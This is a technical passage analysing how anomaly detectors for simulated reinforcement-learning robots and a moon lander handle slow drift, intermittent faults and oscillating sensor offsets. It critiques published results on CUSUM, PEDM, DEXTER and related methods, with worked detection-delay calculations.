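Hong tested a range of drift rates to find how slow a fault has to be before a detector fails, which a single ramp can't show. The tests used four simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, and the four-legged Ant. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, an offset in the robot's velocity readings began to grow by a fixed amount per step, with no upper limit. The policy used the faulty readings, so the robot's behaviour could change as well. The drift rates ranged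 from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step, with 80 runs for each combination of robot, detector setting and drift rate.

All the detectors compare a neural network's errors in predicting the next observation with its errors from before the drift. Hong's main detector smooths the error and raises an alarm when it stays far above normal for several steps in a row. A second kind of detector measures how much the errors vary within a 50-step window. A third does no smoothing and raises an alarm when the errors in a five-step window exceed the 95th or 99th percentile of normal errors.

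For each detector, the share of runs with an alarm rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of drift rates. The table gives the drift rate at which this happened, here called the threshold rate. Each range in the table covers different settings of the main detector, with stricter settings at the upper end. The last column is the threshold rate multiplied by the 700 steps after onset.

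| Robot | Average squared prediction error in normal running | Threshold rate, per step | Offset after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4, if it stays upright |

Hong interprets drift below the threshold rate as absorbed into normal variation. But the length of the run could produce the same pattern. Suppose a detector raises an alarm once the offset reaches a size $c$. At a drift rate $r$, this takes $c/r$ steps, so in a run with $N$ steps after onset there will be an alarm only if

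$$r > \frac{c}{N}.$$

With $c = 1.4$ and 700 steps, the threshold rate is 0.002. If the drift were half as fast, the detector would raise its alarm after 1,400 steps, which is twice the length of the run. In a run ten times as long, the threshold rate would be 0.0002. The detector is the same in both cases, and it hasn't adapted to the drift, because its reference data were collected before the drift began.

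This also accounts for the sharp rise. If $c$ varied from 1.2 to 1.6 between runs, the share of runs with an alarm would rise from 0 to 100% between drift rates of 0.0017 and 0.0023. Hong's fastest drift was 5,000 times as fast as the slowest, so a rise over such a small range would look almost vertical. This assumes that the prediction error grows with the offset, as it should for velocity readings. If the error depended only on how fast the offset was changing, longer runs would help detection much less. Testing longer runs would show which is true, but Hong used only one length.

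So a threshold rate of 0.002 means that the detector tends to miss slower drifts within 700 steps. It doesn't mean that a slower drift could go on forever without an alarm. (A drift that swings back and forth around zero is a different matter.)

### Why a larger model did not help

Hong found almost the same threshold rates with small, medium and large networks, although a more accurate model should make a small drift easier to detect. On HalfCheetah, the average squared error in normal running fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest. Hong attributes the similar threshold rates to the main detector, which divides each error by the usual spread of normal errors. A better network has smaller errors but also a smaller spread, so the ratio stays the same.

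This is true of errors in normal running, but it isn't enough to explain the result. If the drift adds the same amount to the error with either network, dividing by a smaller spread makes the drift stand out more. The threshold rate stays the same only if the better network also reduces the effect of the drift in the same proportion as the spread, and there is no obvious reason it should.

Perhaps the networks were too similar. Squared error fell from 0.254 to 0.145, which means the typical error shrank by about a quarter. The threshold rate might be expected to fall by about a quarter too, for example from 0.002 to 0.0015. That would be easy to miss in a test with 16 drift rates spread over such a wide range, even though Hong spaced them more closely where the threshold seemed likely to be. The experiment shows that a moderately better model makes little difference, but a far better model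 might still help.

Normal prediction error was also a poor guide to differences between robots. Hopper had by far the smallest error but the highest threshold rate. Hong infers that drift affects prediction error more strongly in some robots than in others. A simpler possibility is that Hopper usually fell over before the end of the run, so its detectors had far fewer than 700 steps. The formula above gives a higher threshold rate for shorter runs.

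False alarms make some of the other thresholds harder to interpret. On Walker2d, the detectors raised an alarm in 12% to 44% of runs at the lowest drift rate, which Hong treats as practically no drift. If a detector raises false alarms in 44% of runs, an overall rate of 50% means it detected the drift in only about 11% of the remaining runs. After Hong corrected for this, the threshold rate on Walker2d was about 0.002 for every setting of the main detector, so much of the range in the table is due to false alarms. On Ant, the bottom of the range is the lowest drift rate Hong tested, so the real threshold may be lower. Runs with no drift would have made both results clearer.

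Hong also tried CUSUM on the prediction errors, and it raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. These networks' errors rise and fall during normal running, so even prediction error isn't necessarily steady enough for CUSUM.

### When the robot falls first

On Hopper, a drift rate of 0.05 made the robot fall an average of about 25 steps after the drift began, and none of the detectors raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data, so the robot fell before they could respond.

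According to Hong, the robot falls before the detector raises an alarm only at intermediate drift rates. Very slow drift triggers no alarm. When the drift is slightly faster than the threshold rate, the robot stays up long enough for an alarm. At faster rates the robot falls first, and at extremely fast rates the errors are so large that a few time steps are enough to trigger an alarm. If so, the share of Hopper runs with an alarm must rise, fall and rise again as the drift rate increases. That is hard to reconcile with Hong's other claim that all four robots show a single sharp rise.

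Hopper was also unsteady to begin with. It fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift, and in over 99% of runs at nearly all the other rates. At 0.05, the drift must still have caused nearly all of the early falls. If half of the robots fall within 700 steps anyway, and they are equally likely to fall at any time, only about 2% would fall in the first 25. At much slower rates, it is harder to separate falls caused by the drift from those that would have happened anyway. A policy that kept its balance better might also have lasted the 50 steps that the detectors needed. Walker2d had the same problem to a lesser extent, and the steadier HalfCheetah and Ant didn't have it.

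The experiment tested only particular detectors, so it doesn't establish Hong's claim that this kind of failure is fundamentally unmonitorable. At a drift rate of 0.05, the change in the offset alone adds 0.0025 to the squared prediction error at each step, and that error averages about 0.0024 in normal running. If both figures are on the same scale, the error roughly doubled as soon as the drift began. Whether that is enough for a reliable alarm within 25 steps depends on how much the error normally varies. The detectors may have raised no alarm because there was too little evidence or because they wait too long, and calculating the evidence per step would help show which.

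Danesh and Fern were very unlikely to find this problem, because they left out perturbations that made the agent fail soon after onset. Those are the cases in which a detector has the least time, so good results on their benchmark don't show that a detector would raise an alarm before the agent falls.

### Three meanings of a miss

Saying that a detector "missed" a slow fault can mean that its alarm came later than it would have for a sudden fault, that it raised more false alarms while catching the same share of faulty steps, or that it raised no alarm before the run ended. The experiments provide different evidence for each meaning.

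| Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Later alarm | The window detector's average delay on the lander rose from 27 to 81 steps, but flights without an alarm may account for some of the increase. |
| More false alarms for the same detection | PEDM's false positive rate at 95% detection rose from 0.170 to 0.487. |
| No alarm within the run | Hong's detectors rarely raised an alarm below the threshold rate, and never on Hopper at a drift rate of 0.05. PEDM probably raised none on most lander flights, but this was also true of the step change. |

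Danesh and Fern's result for drift at a horizon of one step is closest to the second row. A lower AUROC means that faulty and normal scores overlap more, so catching the faulty ones tends to cause more false alarms. Danesh and Fern don't report how many more, and they give no separate delays for drift. The lower AUROCs in the follow-up study by Mittag and colleagues are the same kind of evidence.

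A tester can change the kind of errors a detector makes without improving the detector. Lowering PEDM's alarm threshold would produce alarms on more flights, but also more false alarms. Doubling the length of Hong's runs would probably turn many of the missing alarms on HalfCheetah and Ant into late ones. It would change nothing on Hopper, because the robot would still have fallen after 25 steps.

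## Intermittent and periodic faults

Intermittent faults switch on and off after onset. A robot's GPS, for example, can fail in a cluttered area and recover moments later. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) lists communication interference, sensor malfunctions and software bugs as possible causes. *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults Based on Moving Average* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2020) describes these faults as small and short, which makes them even harder to detect than small faults that persist. They also tend to get worse and may become permanent, so detecting a fault while it is still intermittent can prevent a breakdown.

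To imitate such a fault, the tester needs a schedule for switching it on and off. A burst is an unbroken run of steps with the fault on, and a gap is the run of normal steps before the next burst.

### Four kinds of schedule

The simplest schedule gives every step the same chance of a fault, whether or not the previous step had one. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) uses this schedule to apply an outside force to simulated robots, with a probability of 0.15 per step. With probability $p$, bursts of faults last $1/(1-p)$ steps on average and the gaps between them last $1/p$. At 0.15, most bursts last a single step.

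Many real outages last longer than that. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulates bursts of road sensor failure by having each sensor switch between working and failed states with fixed probabilities. If a working sensor fails with probability $a$ per step and a failed one recovers with probability $b$, bursts average $1/b$ steps, gaps average $1/a$, and the fault is on for a share $a/(a+b)$ of the time. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), a sensor sticks or drops to zero with probability 0.05, and the fault always lasts five steps. Such tests are still fairly rare. According to *MEMBOT* (2025), most earlier work on reinforcement learning for robots either assumes that noisy observations are always available or adds noise without modelling outages that last more than one step.

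| Schedule | Share of time on | Average burst | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance of 0.15 per step | 15% | 1.2 steps | 6.7 steps |
| Two states, $a = 0.0176$ and $b = 0.1$ | 15% | 10 steps | 57 steps |
| Chance of 0.05 per normal step, then five steps on | 20% | 5 steps | 20 steps |

A fault's effect can also depend on what the machine is doing. *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (2022) counts a fault as intermittent if it doesn't always produce a wrong output, and gives the example of a logic gate stuck at 1. The gate is always broken, but its output is wrong only when it should be 0. In the moon lander, a fault in the main engine has no effect until the policy fires that engine.

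The fourth schedule is a regular oscillation, such as a sensor offset of $A\sin(2\pi n/P)$ $n$ steps after onset. It has no real gaps, so the figures to report are its amplitude $A$ and period $P$.

For the other schedules, a test report should give the share of time the fault is on, the average burst length, the average gap length and the strength of the fault during a burst. The first two schedules in the table have the same share but very different bursts, so the share alone isn't enough. If the fault depends on an action, the tester has to measure these figures from the recorded flights, because how often the fault is on depends on the policy. With a policy that rarely uses the main engine, the same fault occurs less often and is harder to detect.

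### Three intermittent faults on the moon lander

Mittag and colleagues included three intermittent or periodic faults in OOD-RL-Bench. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The density detector scores how rare the lander's current state is in normal flights.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection | Average delay, out of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
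| Sensor readings drop to zero at random | Window detector | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Actuator sticks at random | Density detector | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
| Physics changes only while the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |

**Zeroed readings.** At each step after onset, each of the lander's eight readings independently drops to zero with probability 0.8 times the severity. No flight could make a height reading fall from 1 to 0 and return a step later, so each burst is large but short.

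The fault also has almost no gaps. Six readings can fail, leaving out the two leg contacts, which are zero in flight anyway. If the severity was 0.8, each of the six failed on 64% of steps, and at least one failed on 99.8% of steps. Even at a severity of 0.1, at least one would fail on 39% of steps, and a window of ten observations would contain a failure 99% of the time. The lander as a whole therefore had a nearly constant fault, even though each sensor failed only intermittently. This makes the AUROC of 0.998 little evidence of how well the detector would catch a single sensor that drops out for a few steps once a minute.

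With the sticking actuator, the lander sometimes repeats an earlier engine action instead of taking the one the policy chose, with a probability that rises with severity. One wrong action changes the lander's motion only slightly, but the lander keeps the extra speed or rotation after the actuator recovers. The effects of separate bursts of the fault can therefore add up in the lander's state, where the density detector picks them up.

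This carry-over doesn't happen in every system. *Detection of Intermittent Faults Based on an Optimally Weighted Moving Average* (2020) assumes that an industrial control system soon returns the process to its normal steady state after each burst, whereas a descending lander has no steady state to return to.

The effects take time to build up, which probably explains why the false positive rate is so high for an AUROC of 0.919. A detector that separated the two flights perfectly except during the first 34 steps after onset would have about the same false positive rate.

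PEDM was at a disadvantage on this fault because it received the action the policy commanded, not the one the lander carried out. Mittag and colleagues recorded both, but none of their detectors compared them. On hardware that reports what its actuators did, this comparison would reveal the fault at the first step where the two actions differed. Oğuz and colleagues use a similar idea for robots that fly or drive in formation. Each robot receives position information along two communication paths and tests whether the two versions agree, so it doesn't need to accumulate evidence over many steps.

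The main-engine fault multiplies the lander's movement as the ordinary step change does, but only on steps when the policy commands the main engine. PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.927 on the step change to 0.636 on this fault, and the window detector's fell from 0.899 to 0.489.

PEDM has an advantage here because the commanded action is one of its inputs. It can compare the effect of a main-engine step with the engine's normal effect, so it gets a consistent signal every time the fault is on. A detector that scores only states gets occasional movements that are somewhat too large, without the action data that would connect them.

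Much of PEDM's loss may come from the labels rather than from any difficulty in detecting the fault. All 334 steps after onset count as perturbed, including those when the main engine is off and the physics is normal. Suppose the engine fires on a share $q$ of the steps, and PEDM separates those steps as well as it did on the ordinary step change but can only guess on the others. Its AUROC would be

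$$0.927\,q + 0.5\,(1-q),$$

which equals 0.636 if $q$ is about 0.32. Even a perfect detector would then reach only 0.66. This is a rough calculation and not a published figure. It assumes that both faults had the same severity and that the lander's earlier faulty movements don't affect its later scores. Mittag and colleagues don't report how often the main engine fired, so it isn't possible to check. A tester can avoid the problem by also calculating an AUROC from only the steps when the fault is on.

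The labels don't explain PEDM's average delay of 334 steps. A delay that long means that PEDM, with its high threshold, raised no alarm on any of the twenty flights. CUSUM was the fastest detector on this fault, with an average delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms were probably false.

### How CUSUM drains between bursts

CUSUM is less suited to recurring faults than it might seem. It keeps subtracting the slack during the gaps between bursts, so the accumulated total falls before the next burst.

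Suppose a normal step scores exactly average and a faulty step scores 2 above average. With a slack of 0.5, each faulty step adds 1.5 to the total and each normal step subtracts 0.5, but the total never falls below zero. The alarm threshold is 5. The table shows the total just after each of four faulty steps.

| Normal steps between faulty ones | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
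| 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The lander gets the same four faulty steps in each row, but only the first row produces an alarm. With one normal step between faults, a fifth faulty step would trigger the alarm. With three normal steps between faults, the total returns to zero before each new fault, so the pattern could repeat forever without an alarm.

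For a regular pattern, the total grows in the long run only if

$$\text{share of time on} \times \text{excess score} > \text{slack}.$$

In this example, the fault has to be on more than a quarter of the time for CUSUM to build up to an alarm over several bursts. If it is on less often, CUSUM raises an alarm only when a single burst lasts the four steps needed to reach the threshold.

Random timing makes this limit less sharp, because some faulty steps fall close together by chance. In two of the schedules, the fault is active 15% of the time. Ignoring noise in the scores, the detector raises an alarm after about 210 steps on average when each step has an independent chance of being faulty, but after about 80 when the faults come in bursts that average ten steps. A tester who tried only one of these schedules could easily misjudge the detector.

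Lowering the slack would reduce the draining, but it would also let more ordinary noise accumulate and so require a higher threshold.

### Matching the detector's memory to the burst

A detector with limited memory avoids some of this trade-off. In *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022) compared CUSUM with two such rules on independent scores whose average rises by one standard deviation for a few steps and then returns to normal. One rule is a CUSUM that uses only the scores in a fixed window of recent steps. The other sums the evidence from the most recent steps, with lower thresholds until it has collected its first few scores. A detection counts only if the alarm comes before the change ends.

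| Rule | Changes lasting 5–10 steps | Changes lasting 7–15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 36.6% detected | 57.4% detected |
| CUSUM with a limited window | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| Moving sum of evidence | 41.8% | 58.1% |

The chance of a false alarm is about 1% in any 10 steps for the shorter changes and in any 15 steps for the longer ones. The choice of rule makes a difference of at most five percentage points, while slightly longer bursts add 16 to 21 points.

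All three rules miss so many short changes because these changes provide too little evidence. Limiting false alarms to a 1% chance in ten steps, or about one per 1,000 steps, requires roughly 6.9 units of evidence. A shift of one standard deviation provides half a unit per step, so a burst of five to ten steps provides only 2.5 to 5 units on average, and most of these bursts end before even a very good detector could be confident.

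Zhao and colleagues worked out that the best window for an intermittent fault is as long as the burst, if the detector compares the average of recent readings with the normal average. A longer window reduces noise, but a window longer than the burst also dilutes the fault with normal readings. For a burst of 10 steps that raises a reading by one standard deviation, the shift in the average is at most 1.4 times the noise in that average with a window of 2 steps, 3.2 times with a window of 10, and 1.6 times with a window of 40. For a permanent fault, a detector with a longer window can always detect a smaller fault.

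In one of their simulations, every burst and every gap lasted at least ten steps. Under their theory, windows should be seven to ten steps long. Windows of this length worked well apart from a few brief errors, whereas windows of one or two steps gave many false and missed alarms. They also require the window to be no longer than the gap so that they can detect the end of each burst, since a longer window would still contain part of one burst when the next began.

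A tester who only wants to know whether the machine has a fault can average over many bursts, but this works well only if the fault is active much of the time. With bursts of 10 steps, a fault that is active half the time gives a clearer signal in a window of more than 40 steps than in one matched to a single burst. If the fault is active 15% of the time, the window has to exceed about 440 steps, which is longer than the lander's whole flight after onset.

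So how much a detector should remember depends on what the alarm is for. An alarm that comes three bursts after a fault first appears is too late for a robot that has to stop before a faulty motor throws it off balance, but still useful to a maintenance crew looking for a loose connection. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, studied the case in which an alarm is useful only within a set number of steps after a burst begins. They proved that the rule with the best average chance of success needs to remember only that many steps. If the alarm must come on the first faulty step, the best rule compares each score with a fixed threshold and ignores earlier scores. This shows that accumulating evidence isn't always an advantage, though the proof assumes independent scores with known distributions, so it doesn't carry over exactly to a flying lander.

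### Can an oscillating sensor escape every detector?

Hong claims that detectors based on prediction error can't detect a sensor offset that oscillates around zero. The tests used the same four simulated robots and 16 drift sizes as the tests of steady drift. The offset in the velocity readings followed a sine wave instead of growing steadily. Its period was 100 steps, so it completed seven cycles in the 700 steps after onset.

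Hong tested six detector settings, drawn from all three kinds of detector, on each robot and reports detection rates indistinguishable from zero for every robot, setting and amplitude, up to the maximum of 0.5. Hong suggests that positive and negative offsets cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift. Since even a detector with no smoothing missed the oscillation, Hong concludes that the problem lies in the prediction error itself and that no detector using it could do better.

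The size of the perturbation offers a simpler explanation. (The following calculation uses Hong's settings but doesn't come from Hong's paper.) A ramp with a drift rate of $r$ reaches an offset of $700r$ by the end of the run, while an oscillation never exceeds its amplitude. The largest oscillation, 0.5, therefore only matches the end point of a ramp with

$$r = \frac{0.5}{700} \approx 0.0007.$$

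That is inside the range of threshold rates on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, and far below the range on Hopper. With many of the detector settings, a ramp that ended at 0.5 would usually have gone undetected too. The oscillation may have been missed because it was small.

Hong also compares the ramp and the oscillation directly on HalfCheetah, with both set to 0.01. The ramp raised the power of the prediction error, a measure of how strongly the error fluctuates, to about 200 times its normal level, while the oscillation left the power roughly unchanged. But the ramp ends at an offset of 7, which is 700 times the oscillation's peak of 0.01.

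A separate problem with the cancellation argument is that Hong's detectors use the squared prediction error. Positive and negative offsets would cancel in a sum of signed errors, but squared errors can't cancel because they are never negative. An offset of −0.5 adds as much to a squared error as an offset of +0.5, apart from a term that depends on the model's own error.

The oscillation's long period could matter more. Part of a one-step prediction error comes from the change in the offset since the previous step, and at an amplitude of 0.5 this change is at most about 0.03. Its square is below 0.001, compared with normal squared errors of 0.002 on Hopper and 0.163 on HalfCheetah. With a period of 10 steps instead of 100, the square would be nearly 100 times as large and might well stand out on Hopper and Ant. The rest of the error depends on how much the offset alters the model's prediction,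 which Hong didn't measure separately.

Small size may not explain every result. The most sensitive settings on HalfCheetah had a threshold rate of 0.0003, which corresponds to a final offset of about 0.2. An oscillation with an amplitude of 0.5 exceeds that offset about 70% of the time, so those settings might have been expected to detect it, if they were among the six. The reported detection rates are also hard to reconcile with the detectors' frequent false alarms on Walker2d. Rates near zero would mean the oscillation made alarms rarer, unless Hong subtracted the false alarms or used different settings.

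A fair test would compare the sine wave with its absolute value, $A\,|\sin(2\pi n/P)|$. At every step, the two offsets have the same size and have changed by the same amount since the previous step, but the absolute value never becomes negative, so its offsets can't cancel. The amplitude should go up to about 3, since a ramp had to reach 2.8 before the strictest setting on HalfCheetah detected it in most runs. The test should also include runs with no drift, runs with a constant offset of $A$, and several periods. If cancellation hides the oscillation, detectors will respond to the absolute value and miss the sine wave. If they respond to both about equally once the amplitude is large enough, Hong's oscillations were too small to detect.

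## Setting up a detector for slow change

Settings that speed up detection on a ramp usually slow it down on a step change, though often by only a few time steps. The calculations below use the same simplified score as before, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A step change raises the score's average by 1, and a ramp raises it by 0.005 per time step until the total increase reaches 1.

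### Reference data and window

The reference data should stay fixed, because continual updates gradually make a slow fault part of the reference. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, describes the same problem in detectors that estimate normal behaviour while they monitor it. Fixed data do not impair the detection of sudden faults, but they do cause false alarms when conditions change harmlessly. If the reference must be updated, the tester can pause updates while the anomaly score is suspiciously high. This helps only if the reference changes slowly enough for the score to rise.

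The window is harder to choose. Suppose a detector averages the last $w$ scores and raises an alarm when the average is three standard deviations above normal. The standard deviation here is that of a $w$-step average. The table shows when the expected average crosses this threshold.

| Window | Step change | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 194 |
| 25 steps | 15 | 132 |
| 50 steps | 22 | 109 |
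| 100 steps | 30 | 110 |
| 200 steps | 43 | 130 |

Lengthening the window from 10 to 50 steps delays detection of the step change by 12 steps and brings detection of the ramp forward by 85. Beyond about 70 steps, the ramp delay rises again because the window includes so many scores from when the fault was weaker. Noise will often trigger the alarm earlier than these figures suggest, particularly on the ramp.

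Ten-step windows are common in detectors for reinforcement learning. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, describe a detector with such a window. For each state variable, it calculates the average over the window and the similarity of the latest reading to the earlier ones. They call the average "highly responsive to slow drifts", but they tested only sudden changes. They announce a version with CUSUM but do not report its detection delays.

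There are reasons to doubt the claim. A ramp of 0.005 per step changes a reading by less than 0.05 within a ten-step window, so the similarity measure will hardly respond. The average does respond, but DEEDEE compares it with averages from all parts of normal episodes, so a cart that is slightly too far to the left on average may still be well within its normal range of positions. DEEDEE's clear advantage is training speed. It trained in about two seconds on a task where a similar detector with hundreds of features took 20 minutes.

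The tester also chooses the horizon for a detector based on prediction error. Danesh and Fern's results favor 10 or 20 steps for a drifting sensor and one step for most sudden faults, so detecting both probably requires two horizons.

### Lowering the CUSUM slack

With its usual settings, a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, CUSUM spends the first 100 steps of the ramp subtracting more than the fault adds. Halving the slack shortens this period to 50 steps, but more noise accumulates, so the threshold has to rise to about 8.6. The simple delay formulas then give:

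| | Slack 0.5, threshold 5 | Slack 0.25, threshold 8.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on the step change | 10 | 11.5 |
| Delay on the ramp | 145 | 109 |
| Average steps between false alarms | about 930 | about 1,000 |

The comparison is fair only if the two rules have similar false alarm rates. Bourazas lists the thresholds that give an average of 1,000 steps between false alarms: 5.071 for a slack of 0.5 and 8.585 for a slack of 0.25. The retuned rule therefore has slightly fewer false alarms than the original. For settings outside the table, Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

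$$\text{steps between false alarms} \approx \frac{e^{x} - x - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad x = 2k(h + 1.166).$$

Replacing $k$ with $k-d$ turns this into the delay for a step change of size $d$. The delay is 10.3 steps for the original rule and 12.1 for the retuned one, so the retuned rule detects the step change a little under two steps later.

The saving on the ramp is much smaller than 36 steps. Knoth lists accurately computed delays for three rules that each raise a false alarm about once in 1,730 steps. The last row of the table comes from Siegmund's approximation.

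| Drift rate | Slack 0.75 | Slack 0.5 | Slack 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 317 | 275 | 231 |
| 0.005 | 112 | 98.6 | 86.6 |
| 0.01 | 69.3 | 61.8 | 56.9 |
| 0.05 | 22.7 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| 0.1 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Step change of 1 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 13.5 |

At a drift rate of 0.005, halving the slack speeds up detection by 12 steps, compared with the 35 predicted by the simple formula. The formula leaves out noise, which often makes the total start climbing before the average score exceeds the slack, and this helps the rule with the larger slack more. At drift rates of 0.05 and above, the rule with the smaller slack is slightly slower. For a tester who cares about slow wear, detecting the ramp 12 steps sooner still seems worth detecting the step change two steps later.

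Lowering the slack helps the detector catch small lasting faults, but it also makes the detector more sensitive to small lasting changes in normal behaviour. These tables don't show this effect because they were calculated with a constant average for normal scores. Suppose the average in some phase of normal flight is 0.25 higher than in the reference data. By Siegmund's approximation, the interval between false alarms falls from 1,000 steps to about 150 with a slack of 0.5, and to about 95 with a slack of 0.25.

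Some software also offers a head start, in which the total begins at half the threshold instead of zero. In an example from the statistics software maker SigmaXL, this cuts the delay on a step change of 1 from 10.38 steps to 6.35, with only slightly more false alarms. A head start only helps much if the fault is present when monitoring begins, so it would look very effective in a test that perturbs the agent from the first step but do almost nothing for a fault that starts 166 steps later.

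### Rules that model the drift

Instead of adjusting a rule designed for step changes, a tester can use one that looks for a trend. For every possible onset in the recent past, such a rule checks how much better a rising line fits the scores than a flat one. If $x_t$ is the score at step $t$ with its normal average subtracted, the evidence is

$$G_t = \max_m \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} i\,x_{t-m+i}\right)^2}{2\sum_{i=1}^{m} i^2},$$

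where $m$ is the number of steps since the supposed onset, and the rule ignores onsets for which the upper sum is negative. The factor $i$ gives the latest scores the most weight. A version for step changes weights all $m$ scores equally.

In industrial statistics, engineers use the term "control charts" for CUSUM and rules like these. When false alarms are very rare, the trend version performs best overall against steady drifts. At more practical false alarm rates, a moving average that tries many memory lengths at once also works well on fast and slow drifts.

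Assuming the right shape helps only a little, however. If the equal-weight version can choose its starting point, it does best by using the last two thirds of the ramp, where it finds 89% as much evidence as the trend version. Evidence on a ramp grows with the cube of time, so the theoretical limit rises only from 118 steps to about 123. The trend version similarly finds 89% of the evidence in a step change, which raises the limit there from 14 steps to just under 16.

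Browne's model also estimates the drift rate. It keeps 2,000 guesses about whether a drift has begun, how fast it is and where the average now lies. At each step it favors the guesses that predicted the latest reading well, and it raises an alarm when guesses that include a drift outnumber the others by a set ratio. Browne tested it on 30 simulated series in which the average fell by 0.04 standard deviations per step for 100 steps, eight times as fast as the example ramp.

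The model raised its alarm 22 to 23 steps after the drift began, depending on the ratio. A similar model built to detect a single jump took 60 to 65 steps, even though Browne gave it the exact final level. Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection, a widely used method that estimates the levels as it runs, took 53 to 61 steps.

Comparison with these methods overstates the improvement. The jump model assumed a change of four standard deviations, so the data favored a change only after the average had moved by two, which takes 50 steps. Browne didn't test CUSUM. Interpolating between Knoth's figures suggests that CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 would need about 25 steps at this drift rate, with one false alarm every 1,730 steps. Browne's model was also given the drift rate to within 10%, and its delay rose when Browne widened that range.

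The model gives more information about the drift than CUSUM does. It estimated the rate reasonably well and reported the end of the drift 30 to 36 steps after the average stopped falling. Neither of the other two methods ever reported the end. The model also has a setting for how much the average may wander randomly. When Browne set this too high, the model could treat the whole drift as random wandering, and it distinguished poorly between drifting and steady periods.

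### DEXTER and weak faults

Nasvytis and colleagues designed a detector called DEXTER for faults that are hard to see in any single step. It takes the last ten observations and calculates hundreds of features for each state variable, such as its median, its number of peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. The features are then scored by an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees in which unusual data points take fewer splits to isolate than ordinary ones. A CUSUM rule accumulates the average score across state variables over time.

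The table compares DEXTER with PEDM, the one-step predictor, on constant faults in the cart-and-pole task. Both use CUSUM. An entry of 200 steps means no alarm was raised.

| Fault | DEXTER, small fault | PEDM, small fault | DEXTER, severe fault | PEDM, severe fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions scaled | 44.8 | 153.1 | 50.4 | 1.7 |
| Noise in actions | 42.1 | 76.3 | 69.4 | 1.7 |
| Constant offset in actions | 44.0 | 200.0 | 52.8 | 1.1 |
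| Changed body mass | 46.2 | 151.3 | 50.9 | 2.9 |
| Outside force | 48.2 | 127.1 | 200.0 | 1.1 |

The small faults resemble the start of a ramp, when the perturbation is still weak. If DEXTER can detect a weak fault in 45 steps, it might detect a ramp before PEDM has much to respond to. But these faults have a constant strength from onset, so they don't test detection on a ramp. A ramp fault keeps growing, and PEDM might raise its alarm first once the fault is large enough.

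It is also doubtful that DEXTER was responding to the small faults at all. In all five rows, its average delay was shorter for the small fault than for the severe one, and its AUROC was higher (0.72 to 0.76 for small faults, 0.55 to 0.71 for severe ones). A detector that was responding to the faults would normally do better on the severe ones. Nasvytis and colleagues report the higher of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so 0.76 could mean that scores fell after the fault began. Haider and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.23 to 0.27 for simple detectors on small faults in this task, which would be 0.73 to 0.77 if reported the same way. They attributed these results to the cart's unusual opening moves. Running DEXTER on episodes without a fault would show how many of its alarms at around 45 steps were real, but Nasvytis and colleagues report no measured false alarm rate.

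DEXTER's results are more convincing where existing sensor noise became correlated from one step to the next, though that change is also sudden. On the cart and pole, DEXTER raised an alarm after 13 to 23 steps, compared with 79 to 199 for PEDM.

### Why results on CUSUM disagree

Nasvytis and colleagues recommend CUSUM, but Hong calls it "fundamentally unsuited" to prediction errors because it raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. In OOD-RL-Bench, CUSUM had the lowest average AUROC of eight detectors.

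The positive result is weaker evidence for CUSUM than it appears, because Nasvytis and colleagues never compared CUSUM with a plain threshold on the same scores. They used CUSUM with both DEXTER and PEDM, so the differences in delay between the two come from their scores. With PEDM's scores, CUSUM's detection delay ranged from 1 step to a whole episode.

Hong's false alarms could come partly from calibration. Hong doesn't give the CUSUM settings, but the runs had 700 steps after the baseline period. If false alarms come once every 930 steps on average, as with the usual one-sided settings, 53% of runs that long will have at least one. If they come once every 465 steps, as when CUSUM is set to detect both rises and falls, 78% will. An average interval of about 230 steps is enough to bring the share of runs with a false alarm to 95%.

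Real scores can easily shorten the interval that much. Bourazas takes a CUSUM rule that should raise a false alarm every 200 steps and calculates what happens when its assumptions fail:

| Normal scores | Steps between false alarms |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 200 |
| Average higher by 0.25 standard deviations | 56 |
| Half of each deviation carries over to the next step | 38 |
| Standard deviation twice as large | 15 |

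A walking robot's prediction errors probably depart from the assumptions in all three ways, because they depend on the phase of each stride. Hong also blames errors that change during normal operation, but such changes are a reason to correct the input rather than reject the rule.

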